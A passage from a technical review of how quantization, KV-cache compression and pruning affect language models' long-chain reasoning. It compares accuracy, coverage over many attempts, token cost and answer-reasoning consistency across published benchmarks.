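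Very large models can tolerate low precision much better. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on AIME 2024. The original solved 22 of the 30 problems, a 2.51-bit version solved 23, and versions at 1.73 and 1.58 bits solved 20 each. A difference of two problems in a single run could easily be chance. The bit counts also describe only the experts, which hold 88% of the weights. The method keeps the more sensitive weights at higher precision, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to the damage.

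### A larger model or more bits?

People often quantize a model in order to fit a larger one into the same memory. They then have to choose between, say, a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, tested such choices with Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using GPTQ and thinking budgets of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens. They counted the memory for the weights and for the KV cache. These are four of their comparisons on AIME 2025:

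| More accurate | Memory, GB | Less accurate | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B at 8 bits, 30K tokens | 13.1 | 14B at 4 bits, 30K tokens | 13.9 |
| 14B at 8 bits, 30K tokens | 20.1 | 32B at 4 bits, 30K tokens | 25.3 |
| 8B at 16 bits, 30K tokens | 19.4 | 32B at 4 bits, 30K tokens | 25.3 |
| 4B at 4 bits, 10K tokens | 3.9 | 1.7B at 8 bits, 18K tokens | 3.9 |

The smaller, more precise model does better in the first three rows, but the larger, more compressed one does better in the last row, even with a shorter thinking budget. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at about 4.2 gigabytes of weights, the size of the 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Below that size, extra memory helps more when used for additional weights. Above it, longer reasoning is the better use until accuracy levels off.

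Using tests that models answered in a single pass, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer concluded in 2023 that 4 bits was generally the best use of memory at every model size. Longer reasoning changes this partly because of the KV cache, which takes up little memory for a short answer. Going from 16 to 4 bits shrinks the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model by 67%. With a cache for 30,000 tokens included, the total shrinks by only 43%, so the same loss of precision saves a smaller share of memory.

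The cache cannot be the whole explanation, though, because 4 bits was usually the best choice on GPQA-Diamond with the same models and thinking budgets. Since memory use is the same on both benchmarks, lower precision must reduce accuracy more on AIME, or additional parameters must improve it less. Kim and colleagues suggest that mathematics depends on precise weights, while scientific questions depend on knowledge, which a model with more weights can hold more of. They did not test this explanation separately.

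Whether a larger model at low precision beats a smaller one at full precision also depends on how much better the larger model is to begin with. On LiveCodeBench, Liu and colleagues found that 3-bit versions of two 32-billion-parameter models beat a 16-bit model with 7 billion parameters by about 17 points, although their weights took up about the same space. But at full precision, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was already 19 points ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one. The Qwen3 models are much closer together. Alimaskina and colleagues measured 93.0% on MATH-500 for the 32-billion-parameter version and 92.4% for the 8-billion-parameter one, so size gives the larger model less of an advantage.

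Better quantization could also move the turning point. Kim and colleagues used only GPTQ, without quantization-aware training. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) studies models trained for low precision and estimates that 1 or 2 bits per weight makes the best use of 8 gigabytes, counting only the memory for weights.

Storing weights at lower precision saves a smaller share of memory on a busy server, because the server stores the weights once for all users but needs a separate cache for each request. With 16 requests of 30,000 tokens each, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needs about 66 gigabytes for the caches and 7.5 for its 16-bit weights. Cutting the weights to 4 bits saves only 7% of the total memory.

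## What appears when the model's working memory is compressed?

The KV cache grows during reasoning because each attention layer stores a key and a value for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value holds the information they take from it. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the keys and values take about 66 kilobytes per token in Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. At that rate, a 30,000-token chain of thought takes about 2 gigabytes.

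There are two ways to shrink the cache. Eviction drops whole tokens, so the model can no longer look them up, while quantization only makes each key and value less exact.

Some newer models avoid most of this growth. In Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 layers use ordinary attention. The other 48 summarize all earlier text in a recurrent state, a set of matrices whose size never changes. In its simplest form, the update for each token is

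new state = α × old state + v kᵀ

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old content fade, and v kᵀ is a matrix built from the new token's value and key. The whole state takes up about 151 megabytes regardless of context length. But each user needs a separate state, so engineers quantize these states too.

Developers have mostly tested memory compression on long prompts with short answers. In these tests, the model typically reads the whole prompt with its memory intact, the software compresses that memory once, and the answer ends a few tokens later. During long reasoning, the software compresses the memory repeatedly, and everything the model writes next depends on what is left. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) points out that an eviction method must also choose what to drop without seeing the text that follows.

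### Dropping tokens from the cache

In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu and colleagues tested eviction on short prompts that need long answers. They used one general model and four reasoning models on eight benchmarks covering mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500), common sense (CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA), logic (StrategyQA and FOLIO) and reading comprehension (ReClor and DROP). The caches held 128 to 512 tokens. The five eviction methods differ in what they keep:

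- **StreamingLLM** keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones.
- **H2O** keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far.
- **SnapKV-D** keeps the tokens that the latest stretch of text attends to most, and repeats the selection every 128 tokens.
- **KNorm** keeps tokens with small key vectors, which tend to attract attention.
- **R-KV** combines attention with a measure of similarity, so that it can drop repetitive text.

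These are the results for a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Llama 8B, with a cache of 128 tokens and then of 512:

| Method | GSM8K, % correct | MATH-500, % correct | OpenBookQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 70 | 46 | 84 |
| SnapKV-D | 72 → 72 | 42 → 41 | 82 → 81 |
| H2O | 37 → 61 | 20 → 36 | 48 → 84 |
| StreamingLLM | 6 → 56 | 3 → 29 | 7 → 52 |
| KNorm | 0 → 28 | 0 → 6 | 3 → 70 |
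| R-KV | 5 → 17 | 3 → 2 | 7 → 32 |

With the cache limited to 512 tokens, H2O matches the full cache on OpenBookQA but loses 10 points on MATH-500. SnapKV-D loses almost nothing. On the reasoning models, SnapKV-D was the strongest method overall, followed by H2O. On the general model, the best method depended on the benchmark.

Liu and colleagues capped each attempt at 2,048 tokens, which is too short to show that SnapKV-D preserves long reasoning. With its full cache, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 47% of MATH-500 under this cap, while Lucas and colleagues measured 93.6% for the same model with a higher token limit. So even without compression, the cap removed about half of the problems the model could solve, probably those with the longest solutions.

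The original SnapKV did worse in other tests. In *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept about a quarter of the cache and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. For the Llama-based model, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 37.5% with SnapKV and to 48.1% with R-KV. R-KV did much better here than in the table above, perhaps because the caches were larger or because Liu and colleagues used their own version of R-KV.

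Eviction can also lengthen reasoning, as weight quantization does. With R-KV on MATH-500, average output grew 39% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, from 3,268.7 to 4,538.1 tokens, and 79% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 4,409.8 to 7,891.7. Zhu and colleagues found that as many as 399 of the 500 problems took more tokens, so the increase cannot come only from a few very long outputs. The extra tokens cancel part of the saving from a smaller cache.

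### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A compressed model may also reach the right answer without being able to justify it. Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, tested this by replaying one fixed chain of thought. Qwen3-8B first solved each problem with its full cache. Ai and colleagues then gave it the same question and reasoning again, compressed only the memory of the reasoning, and let it write the final response. They tried ten eviction methods, usually with a cache of 256 tokens, and KIVI, which keeps every token at 2 bits. They used three measures:

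- **Accuracy** is the share of final answers that are correct.
- **Answer–chain consistency** measures whether the written reasoning supports the answer. Another language model judged this, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 94.6% of 400 outputs. The table gives the share of correct answers whose reasoning was not fully correct.
- **Perturbation faithfulness** measures how well the model resists a false claim. Ai and colleagues inserted a wrong answer at the start, middle or end of the reasoning and counted how often the final answer stayed the same.

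| Memory | AIME 2024–26: accuracy, % | Faulty reasoning, % of correct answers | Answer unchanged, % | GPQA-Diamond: accuracy, % | Faulty reasoning, % of correct answers | Answer unchanged, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 67.4 | 4.3 | 92.8 | 57.7 | 42.3 | 95.9 |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 67.4 | 4.5 | 90.7 | 58.8 | 55.5 | 92.9 |
| SnapKV | 50.0 | 65.5 | 61.6 | 56.7 | 76.9 | 82.7 |
| R-KV | 49.6 | 58.7 | 57.7 | 55.4 | 88.6 | 80.8 |
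| LagKV | 36.3 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 57.9 | 90.2 | 81.5 |
| StreamingLLM | 20.0 | 23.5 | 22.8 | 46.8 | 64.2 | 49.1 |

On GPQA-Diamond, SnapKV lowers accuracy by only one point, but the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rises from 42% to 77%. To check whether compression caused such faults, Ai and colleagues looked at AIME problems that the model answered correctly with both the full and compressed caches, and where its full-cache reasoning was sound. With compression, the reasoning was faulty in 64.8% of these cases under SnapKV and 4.2% under KIVI.

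When false claims changed the compressed model's answer on AIME, it usually switched to something other than the inserted answer. With SnapKV, the model changed its answer 38% of the time but adopted the inserted answer only 2% of the time.

The chain of thought usually contains the answer already, so the cache only has to preserve that answer, and the replay doesn't test whether a compressed model can still solve the problem. In 94% of SnapKV's correct AIME answers with faulty reasoning, the model reached the answer first and built a justification around it, compared with 58% for the full cache.

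When the model reasoned with a compressed cache from the start, accuracy alone showed the damage. Its AIME 2026 score fell from 56.7% to 26.7% with SnapKV, and none of the correct answers had faulty reasoning. The gap between answers and reasoning therefore matters most when someone compresses the cache after the model has finished reasoning.

KIVI's results suggest that losing tokens does more harm than losing precision, but 2-bit storage still reduced accuracy on RULER, a test of finding facts in long texts, from 78.9% to 64.3%.

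### Rounding the recurrent state

A model with a recurrent state uses the stored state for every update, so a rounding error in one step carries over into the next. Yao and colleagues rounded Qwen3.8-27B's state after every token. HMMT in the table is a mathematics contest run by students at Harvard and MIT:

| State | MMLU, % correct | MATH-500, % correct | AIME 2026, % correct | HMMT 2026, % correct |
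|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit reference | 82.3 | 97.6 | 87.7 | 74.2 |
| 8-bit, uniform | 82.2 | 97.0 | 78.5 | 58.7 |
| 6-bit, uniform | 78.9 | 87.4 | 34.0 | 16.7 |
| 6-bit, STEPQuant | 82.2 | 97.4 | 87.2 | 73.3 |

Storing the state in 8 bits causes little apparent loss on MMLU and MATH-500 but lowers the HMMT score by 15 points. The reference model averaged about 1,700 tokens on MATH-500 and 18,000 on HMMT. STEPQuant avoids nearly all the loss by giving more bits to the parts of the state where errors are large or last long, and by adjusting the rounding steps to each matrix's rows and columns.

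HMMT problems are harder as well as longer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating it. Its software updates the stored state only once every 16 tokens and keeps the recent inputs in a buffer. It can also store two copies of the state, a 4-bit copy for producing outputs and a more precise one for updates, so the 4-bit rounding errors never enter later updates.

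With a single 4-bit copy, a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA lost 12.5 points on GPQA-Diamond. Liou and colleagues sorted the questions into quarters by the length of the reference model's answers. In the two quarters with the shortest answers, the model lost at most 2 points. In the two with the longest answers, it lost 20.9 and 28.2 points with the single copy, but only 2.0 and 3.4 with separate copies.

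Long inputs had no such effect. On a version of RULER with prompts of about 130,000 tokens and answers of 18 to 81 tokens, all four models tested stayed within 0.3 points of the reference, even with a single 4-bit copy. Each model read the prompt at full precision, and the software then rounded the state at most about six times. In the reasoning tests, the software rounded the state hundreds of times or more per answer.

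Part of the GPQA-Diamond loss came from unfinished answers. The 4-bit Nemotron model ran out of tokens in 20.7% of attempts, compared with 5.7% for the reference. Where both versions finished, the loss was only 2.8 points, although those questions were probably easier. Severe damage can also appear in fairly short answers. A smaller Nemotron model, with 4 billion parameters, lost 21 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the reference version's answers averaged 2,900 tokens.

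Longer answers also tend to come from harder questions. To separate length from difficulty, Liou and colleagues fed the same books to every version of a model, one token at a time, and compared next-token probabilities. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose working memory was stored as a single 4-bit copy, the KL divergence from the reference grew with length and reached 0.136 at 128,000 tokens. With updates at full precision, it was 0.0038.

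### How errors can fade and still build up

Yao and colleagues also put a single rounding error into Qwen3.8-27B's state and followed its effect on the output. The effect averaged 50% of its size at the first step over steps 2 to 16, 15% up to step 128, and 4% up to step 1,024.

Yet when the model was fed about 64,000 tokens of text with a uniform 6-bit state, its predictions kept getting worse. Between 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, it gave the correct next token about one-seventh of the probability that the reference did, on a geometric average. Over the last 8,000 tokens, it gave about one forty-eighth.

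The two results differ partly because the formats differ. Yao and colleagues measured the fading error with STEPQuant's more careful rounding, under which predictions hardly drifted. But the results would be compatible even with the same format, because every token adds a new error and errors fade very slowly in some parts of the state.

Suppose each token adds one unit of error, always in the same direction, and the state keeps a fixed fraction of the old error at each step. Layers divide their state into independent units called heads, which can forget at different speeds:

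| Fraction kept per token | One error after 1,000 tokens | Total after 1,000 | Total after 16,000 | Total after 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 0.905 | 952 | 7,981 | 9,983 |
| Average of 24 fast heads and one slow head | 0.036 | 134 | 415 | 495 |

In the last row, a single error has almost vanished after a thousand tokens, but the total error more than triples afterwards because one head forgets slowly. The real state behaves similarly. Under uniform 6-bit rounding, heads that forget more slowly built up more error (rank correlation 0.80), and the slowest quarter of heads held 52.5% of the error. Errors may also spread between layers, since a distorted state changes what later layers store. Yao and colleagues did not measure how much each effect contributes to the drift.

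Rounding to the nearest value tends to push similar numbers in the same direction, so the errors add up, as in the table. Stochastic rounding instead rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, so the errors partly cancel.

A short test can therefore favour the wrong method. Liou and colleagues tested a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model with a single 4-bit copy of its state. After 1,000 tokens, rounding to the nearest value gave half the KL divergence of stochastic rounding. After 32,000 tokens, it gave 13 times the divergence of stochastic rounding, and the numbers in the state overflowed before 128,000 tokens.

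## Do many samples show a lost ability or only a less reliable one?

Suppose a reference model solves each of ten problems half the time. One pruned version, model A, solves all ten a quarter of the time. Another, model B, still solves five of them half the time but never solves the other five. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, so their average accuracy cannot tell them apart. Their coverage can:

| Coverage (%) after | 1 attempt | 2 | 4 | 16 |
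|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50 | 75 | 94 | 100 |
| Model A | 25 | 44 | 68 | 99 |
| Model B | 25 | 38 | 47 | 50 |

More attempts make up for Model A's lower reliability, but they don't recover Model B's lost ability to solve half of the problems.

With real models, whether an ability looks lost or only less reliable depends on how many attempts the experimenter runs. If a model would solve a problem once in 5,000 attempts, 2,048 attempts will all fail about two-thirds of the time. Coverage can therefore prove that a model still reaches a correct answer, but not that an ability is gone.

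### Removing experts, width or layers

Song and Zheng ran the largest test of this kind on pruned models. They removed experts, feed-forward width or whole layers, without retraining, from three mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from Alibaba, GLM-4.7-Flash from Z.ai and Gemma-4-26B-A4B from Google. They also removed width and layers from four dense models, which have no separate experts.

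Song and Zheng usually drew 2,048 attempts per problem on AIME 2026 and on Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems. On HumanEval+ (164 short programming tasks) and 175 LiveCodeBench problems, they usually drew 512. They summarize the damage with two ratios:

accuracy retention = pass@1 of the modified model / pass@1 of the reference model

coverage retention = coverage of the modified model / coverage of the reference model, at the same number of attempts

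On AIME, the original Qwen3.6 model had a pass@1 of 69.6% and covered 96.7% of the problems, or 29 of 30. With half of its experts removed, its pass@1 fell to 63.5% and its coverage stayed the same, so it retained 91% of its accuracy and 100% of its coverage.

Averaged over the four benchmarks, this pruned model kept 92.8% of its accuracy and 100.6% of its coverage. GLM-4.7-Flash kept only 75.8% of its accuracy but 100.4% of its coverage, so it closely resembles model A. Removing half of the feed-forward width or half of the layers did far more harm:

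| Half removed | Qwen3.6: total parameters, billions | Active, billions | Coverage retention, % | GLM-4.7: total parameters, billions | Active, billions | Coverage retention, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 34.66 | 2.95 | 100 | 29.94 | 3.58 | 100 |
| Experts | 18.54 | 2.94 | 100.6 | 16.05 | 3.58 | 100.4 |
| Feed-forward width | 18.49 | 2.38 | 48.4 | 15.80 | 2.46 | 18.8 |
| Layers | 17.84 | 1.73 | 9.4 | 14.70 | 1.92 | 5.4 |

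Removing experts and narrowing the feed-forward blocks reduce total size equally, but narrowing removes more of the active parameters (those the model uses for one token). Each layer of Qwen3.6 has 256 experts, and a token passes through only eight of them plus a shared one. With half of the experts gone, each token still passes through eight, so the number of active parameters hardly changes. Narrowing shrinks the blocks that every token passes through. The narrowed Qwen3.6 model uses about a fifth fewer parameters per token than the one with fewer experts, and the narrowed GLM model almost a third fewer.

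A mixed pruning experiment fits the same explanation. Song and Zheng removed half of Qwen3.6's experts, a tenth of its layers and about 30% of its feed-forward width. The resulting model had about as many total parameters as the version made by removing 70% of the experts alone (12.45 billion versus 12.12 billion), but fewer active parameters (2.39 billion versus 2.93 billion). It covered 25 AIME problems, compared with 29 for the expert-only version, and its pass@1 was 16.7%, compared with 51.2%.

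The number of active parameters doesn't fully explain the results. Removing 80% of the experts leaves 2.93 billion active parameters, almost as many as in the original, yet AIME pass@1 falls to 13.1%. Results also differ between models. With half of its experts removed, Gemma covered only 20% of AIME problems, and with 80% removed it solved none. Gemma's design may not be the cause, because the original Gemma often ran into the token cap and the generation settings differed.

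High retention also doesn't mean that pruning was worthwhile. With three-quarters of its experts removed, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model still covered 28 AIME problems, as many as before. The unpruned 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model also covered 28 and did better than the pruned model on both programming benchmarks.

### The cost of reaching the same coverage

A model can keep its coverage and still be too expensive to use. To measure this, Song and Zheng multiplied the attempts needed to reach a target by the mean length of an attempt. The target was 90% of the reference model's final coverage, which is 87.0% on AIME. For Qwen3.6, this gives:

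| Experts removed | Attempts per problem | Mean tokens per attempt | Tokens per problem | Relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4,924 | 98,000 | 1 |
| 50% | 22 | 4,997 | 110,000 | 1.12 |
| 80% | 1,319 | 4,451 | 5.9 million | 59.63 |

With 80% of its experts removed, the model still covers 27 of 30 problems at the full budget, or 93% of what the original model covers. But it needs almost 60 times as many tokens to reach the target, so the coverage ratio alone makes the damage look milder than it is. Each attempt is only a tenth shorter than the original model's.

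These attempt counts assume the same number of attempts on every problem, including those the model solves on the first try, so a user who stopped at the first correct answer would need fewer attempts. The counts are also uncertain because AIME has so few problems. With 75% of the experts removed, the estimate was 246 attempts, with a 95% interval from 23 to 824.

The number of attempts needed to reach the target can also distinguish pruning methods that have the same coverage. Song and Zheng compared three ways of choosing which half of the experts to keep, and all three pruned versions solved the same 29 AIME problems. Their own method, RAZOR, had a pass@1 of 63.5% and needed 22 attempts. A method based on the size of each expert's output had a pass@1 of 59.4% and needed 58. The version that kept the most frequently used experts needed only 14.

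A four-point gap in pass@1 can go with such a large gap in attempts because pass@1 averages over all problems, while the number of attempts needed to reach 87% coverage depends mostly on the few hardest problems the model still solves. Careful selection of experts did matter for coverage itself, since a version that kept experts simply by their position in the list covered 43.3%.

### One-bit weights

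Quantization can produce the same pattern. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) compared a one-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B with the 16-bit original on four programming benchmarks, drawing 50 attempts per task. The four included MBPP+, which consists of short tasks, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks have more complex instructions.

| Benchmark | pass@1, %: 16-bit → 1-bit | Coverage at 50 attempts, %: 16-bit → 1-bit | Attempts to match one 16-bit attempt |
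|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3 → 85.5 | 98.2 → 98.2 | 2 |
| MBPP+ | 77.2 → 68.9 | 88.6 → 87.3 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8 → 14.6 | 34.3 → 35.4 | 2 |
| BigCodeBench | 26.7 → 19.2 | 70.8 → 72.3 | 2 |

The one-bit model lost up to 8.3 points on a single attempt but at most 1.3 points of coverage. The last column shows the smallest number of attempts tested at which the one-bit model did at least as well as one attempt from the original. The one-bit model chose among its programs by running some visible tests. Matching one attempt is an easier target than reaching 90% of the original's coverage, so these small numbers are not comparable with Song and Zheng's.

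The LiveCodeBench row is weak evidence. At either precision, only about a quarter of the outputs contained the code block required for grading, so the scores partly measure formatting. On MBPP+, the one-bit model took about 2.4 times as long to make four attempts as the original took to make one, although its weights needed only a fourteenth of the memory.

The same measurements can detect problems that a model no longer solves even with many attempts. Galanti and colleagues also compared 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding models. On BigCodeBench, the smaller model was 8.7 points behind on one attempt but only 1.4 points behind in coverage. On LiveCodeBench, it was still 5.7 points behind after 50 attempts. Because these models differed in size from the start, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of compression, but it does show that a gap can remain after 50 attempts.

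Results for removing individual weights fall in between. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pass@1 with pass@100 on HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+, in *ACE-Compression*. Their 4-bit models kept most of their first-attempt success, while models with half of their weights removed lost more. Sampling 100 programs per problem recovered part of the loss from compression.

### Which problems change

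Two models with equal coverage may solve different problems. With half of its experts removed, Qwen3.6 still solved all 29 AIME problems that the original model had solved. With 80% removed, it solved 26 of those 29 and one new problem. On Minerva, the model with 80% removed solved 23 problems that the original had not and failed 14 that the original had solved, so its coverage rose from 226 to 235 problems even though its pass@1 fell.

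Single answers show similar turnover. Across 1,707 comparisons in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), the median share of answers that changed was about five times the median net change in accuracy.

Some of the turnover in which problems get solved must be due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, a run of 2,048 attempts will include a success about 64% of the time. Almost half the time, only one of two runs of the same model would solve that problem. Running the original model a second time would show how much turnover to expect without pruning.

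Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured how large this effect can be in small samples. They trained the same model five times, changing only the random seed, and drew 16 responses per problem from each copy. They counted a problem as solved if a copy got it right at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best copy for each problem seemed to raise the share solved by 11.3 points over the best single copy. But when they shuffled the results among the copies, 9.6 of those points remained. Song and Zheng drew far more responses, so this effect applies mainly to their rarest successes.

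The gain on Minerva is also poor evidence of new ability because weaker models can do better on this measure. The original Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters covered 90.1% of Minerva, while the 4-billion-parameter one covered 83.8%, even though the larger model scored higher on a single attempt (55.5% against 42.3%). This may be because weaker models give more varied answers. Pruning can also make answers more varied. With half of GLM's experts removed, the average overlap in four-word sequences between attempts at the same problem fell from 0.316 to 0.249. Differences in how Song and Zheng graded some Minerva answers add to the uncertainty.

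Success rates on individual problems are more informative than the number of problems solved at least once. The original Qwen3.6 model solved 22 AIME problems in at least half of its attempts. It still reached that rate on 21 of the 22 after losing half of its experts, but on only one after losing 40% of its feed-forward width.

### Problems with longer answers

Problems that the original model always solves are not equally safe. Song and Zheng selected problems that the original had solved in every attempt, then split them into halves by the length of its answers. After they removed 30% of the feed-forward width, the half with longer answers did worse in every case:

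| Model and benchmark | Problems in each half | pass@1 after pruning, shorter answers, % | pass@1 after pruning, longer answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, LiveCodeBench | 14 | 65.0 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.6, HumanEval+ | 60 | 66.2 | 47.9 |
| GLM-4.7, HumanEval+ | 20 | 88.7 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.6, Minerva | 35 | 95.9 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7, Minerva | 8 | 82.5 | 58.6 |

All 14 LiveCodeBench problems in the longer half still had at least one correct attempt, and few of the failures were due to cut-offs. The model had become much less reliable on problems it had previously solved on every attempt.

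Length may not be the cause, because a perfect record can hide differences in difficulty. A model with a true success rate of 99.9% on a problem has about a 60% chance of solving it in all 512 attempts. The problems with longer answers may already have had slightly lower success rates before pruning. To use more problems, Song and Zheng also compared problems whose original success rates were within two percentage points of each other. On the two programming benchmarks, the half with longer answers lost more accuracy in all 32 combinations of model and pruning level. On AIME, it did so in only 8 of 16, which is no better than chance.

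Lower success rates and longer attempts both increase the number of tokens a model uses per correct answer, and their effects multiply. In one group of 14 LiveCodeBench problems, GLM's pass@1 fell from 96.3% to 29.9% and its average answer grew from 436 to 1,873 tokens. It still solved every problem at least once, but used 13.84 times as many tokens per correct answer.

### Is every problem harder by the same factor?

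If a pruned model covers fewer problems, the cause could still be an even loss of reliability. Problems that the original rarely solved would then become too rare to appear within the budget. Song and Zheng check this with a uniform-loss reference, which predicts coverage under the assumption that pruning reduced every success rate by the same factor:

1. Divide the pruned model's pass@1 by the original's to get the share of successes to keep, a.
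2. Go through the original model's recorded attempts. Keep each success with probability a and count the rest as failures.
3. Calculate the coverage that remains. If the original solved a problem c times, the chance that at least one success survives is 1 − (1 − a)^c. The average over all problems is the predicted coverage at the full budget.
4. Subtract this prediction from the pruned model's actual coverage.

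For example, if a is 0.5, a problem with ten recorded successes has a 99.9% chance of staying covered, and one with a single success has a 50% chance. In the opening example, a is 0.5 for both models, and the predicted coverage at 16 attempts is 99%. Model A matches this prediction, while model B falls 49 points short.

Song and Zheng found both patterns on AIME:

| Model and pruning | Actual coverage, % | Predicted by uniform loss, % |
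|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 75% of experts removed | 96.7 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3.6, 40% of feed-forward width removed | 63.3 | 92.1 |
| Gemma, 50% of experts removed | 20.0 | 84.0 |

If the narrowed Qwen3.6 model had only become less reliable, evenly across problems, it would have solved 27 or 28 of them. It solved 19. The 95% interval for this 28.7-point shortfall runs from about 13 to 45 points, so chance in which problems were selected is unlikely to explain it. On LiveCodeBench, the same model fell 46.9 points short.

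However, the size of the shortfall depends on how an even loss is defined. Song and Zheng also tried defining it as a reduction in the odds of success by a constant factor. Dividing the odds by ten turns a success rate of 90% into 47%, and a rate of 10% into 1.1%, so hard problems lose a much larger share of their successes than easy ones. Compared with this prediction, the narrowed model's shortfall on AIME is 12.6 points (about four problems) instead of 28.7.

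The odds-based version may well be more realistic, since compression tends to change close decisions more than clear-cut ones. Most of the apparent loss on AIME could then be a loss of reliability that is greatest on difficult problems. The LiveCodeBench result is stronger because the shortfall is larger and the benchmark has almost six times as many problems.

Coverage can also match the prediction when the model has become worse at some problems. If pruning changed the success rates on two problems from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, coverage would stay the same at every number of attempts, even though the first problem had become much harder.

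Losses also differ between kinds of task. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) used the losses of unrelated models on the same task and answer format to predict how much of each ability a compressed model would lose. In all 23 cases, this was more accurate than assuming a uniform decline.

### Finding the right answer among many

Pruning can also make it harder for a user without an answer key to pick the right attempt. With 75% of its experts removed, Qwen3.6 still covered 96.7% of AIME problems, the same as the original. But majority voting over its answers was right on only 66.7%, compared with 90.0% for the original.

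Song and Zheng also calculate how much of the available improvement voting achieves:

share recovered = (majority accuracy − pass@1) / (coverage − pass@1)

For the original model this is (90.0 − 69.6) / (96.7 − 69.6), or about 75%. For the pruned model, whose pass@1 was 38.5%, it is about 48%.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains why extra attempts do not close the gap between coverage and voting accuracy. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Suppose pruning lowers the chance of the correct answer from 50% to 25%. If the wrong answers are all different, the correct one still wins. But if one wrong answer comes up 30% of the time, it will almost always win given enough attempts, even as coverage approaches 100%. For anyone who relies on voting, a moderate loss of reliability can therefore amount to a complete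 loss of the ability.

Undamaged models have this gap as well, as Brown and colleagues found, so only the increase counts as damage.

In programming, running tests can replace the vote, but the tests have to separate right programs from wrong ones. Galanti and colleagues drew 50 attempts per BigCodeBench task from a 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters. Choosing among them with the benchmark's visible tests gave 67.9% accuracy. Choosing with tests the model wrote itself gave 53.5%, not much above the 46.3% from a single attempt. Many right and wrong programs gave identical results on the model's own tests.

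Coverage also counts lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and the model reached full coverage after 8,192 attempts. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, but guessing 2,048 random integers per problem would still cover about 87% of the problems.

Pruned models do not spread their guesses evenly over the possible answers. With half of its layers removed, Qwen3.6 gave two correct answers in 61,440 AIME attempts, while random integers would have given about 61. A less damaged model may guess better because it can narrow down the possible answers. At least one of Song and Zheng's rare successes came from an invalid derivation. Guessing cannot explain the results with half of the experts removed, since that model still solved most problems in more than half of its attempts. With 80%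 of the experts removed, guessing could explain some of the last few problems covered.

To limit the effect of luck, Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in at least a chosen share of its attempts. In the opening example, model A solves all ten problems at a threshold of 20% and none at 40%, while model B solves five at either threshold. Model A is therefore better for a user who can check many answers, and model B for one who needs a correct answer in at least 40% of attempts.

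### Why removing layers looked so much worse

Song and Zheng's results with half of the experts removed seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who removed two layers and could not close the resulting gap with up to 32 attempts. Most of the difference comes from removing layers rather than experts. When Song and Zheng removed 30% of Qwen3.6's layers, the number of AIME problems it solved at least once in 2,048 attempts fell from 29 to three. Doubling the token cap raised this only to five.

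The limit of 32 attempts can also make a less reliable ability look lost. In Monjur and colleagues' tests, removing two layers cut Qwen3-8B's AIME accuracy to about 23% of its original level. If every problem's success rate fell by that factor, a problem that the original model solved 10% of the time would drop to 2.3%. The original would solve it within 32 attempts 97% of the time, and the pruned model only 53% of the time. Within 2,048 attempts, both would almost certainly solve it. Wang and colleagues' lower curve could therefore partly reflect problems that their pruned models still solved occasionally.

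Mild layer removal can leave coverage mostly intact. Removing a tenth of Qwen3.6's layers lowered its AIME pass@1 from 69.6% to 48.1%, but its coverage fell only from 29 problems to 28.

The choice of layers matters at least as much as their number. Song and Zheng removed two of GLM's 47 layers, about 4%, in two ways. The pruned model covered 90% of AIME problems when they chose the layers whose removal least hurt its predictions on sample text, but 10% when they removed late layers and kept the final ones. Wang and colleagues' reverse-order method also removes late layers and keeps the last one, and their other two methods don't test how well the pruned model predicts text. Their models may have lost abilities that a better choice of layers would have preserved.

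## Can further training raise the first-try score and narrow what a model can solve?

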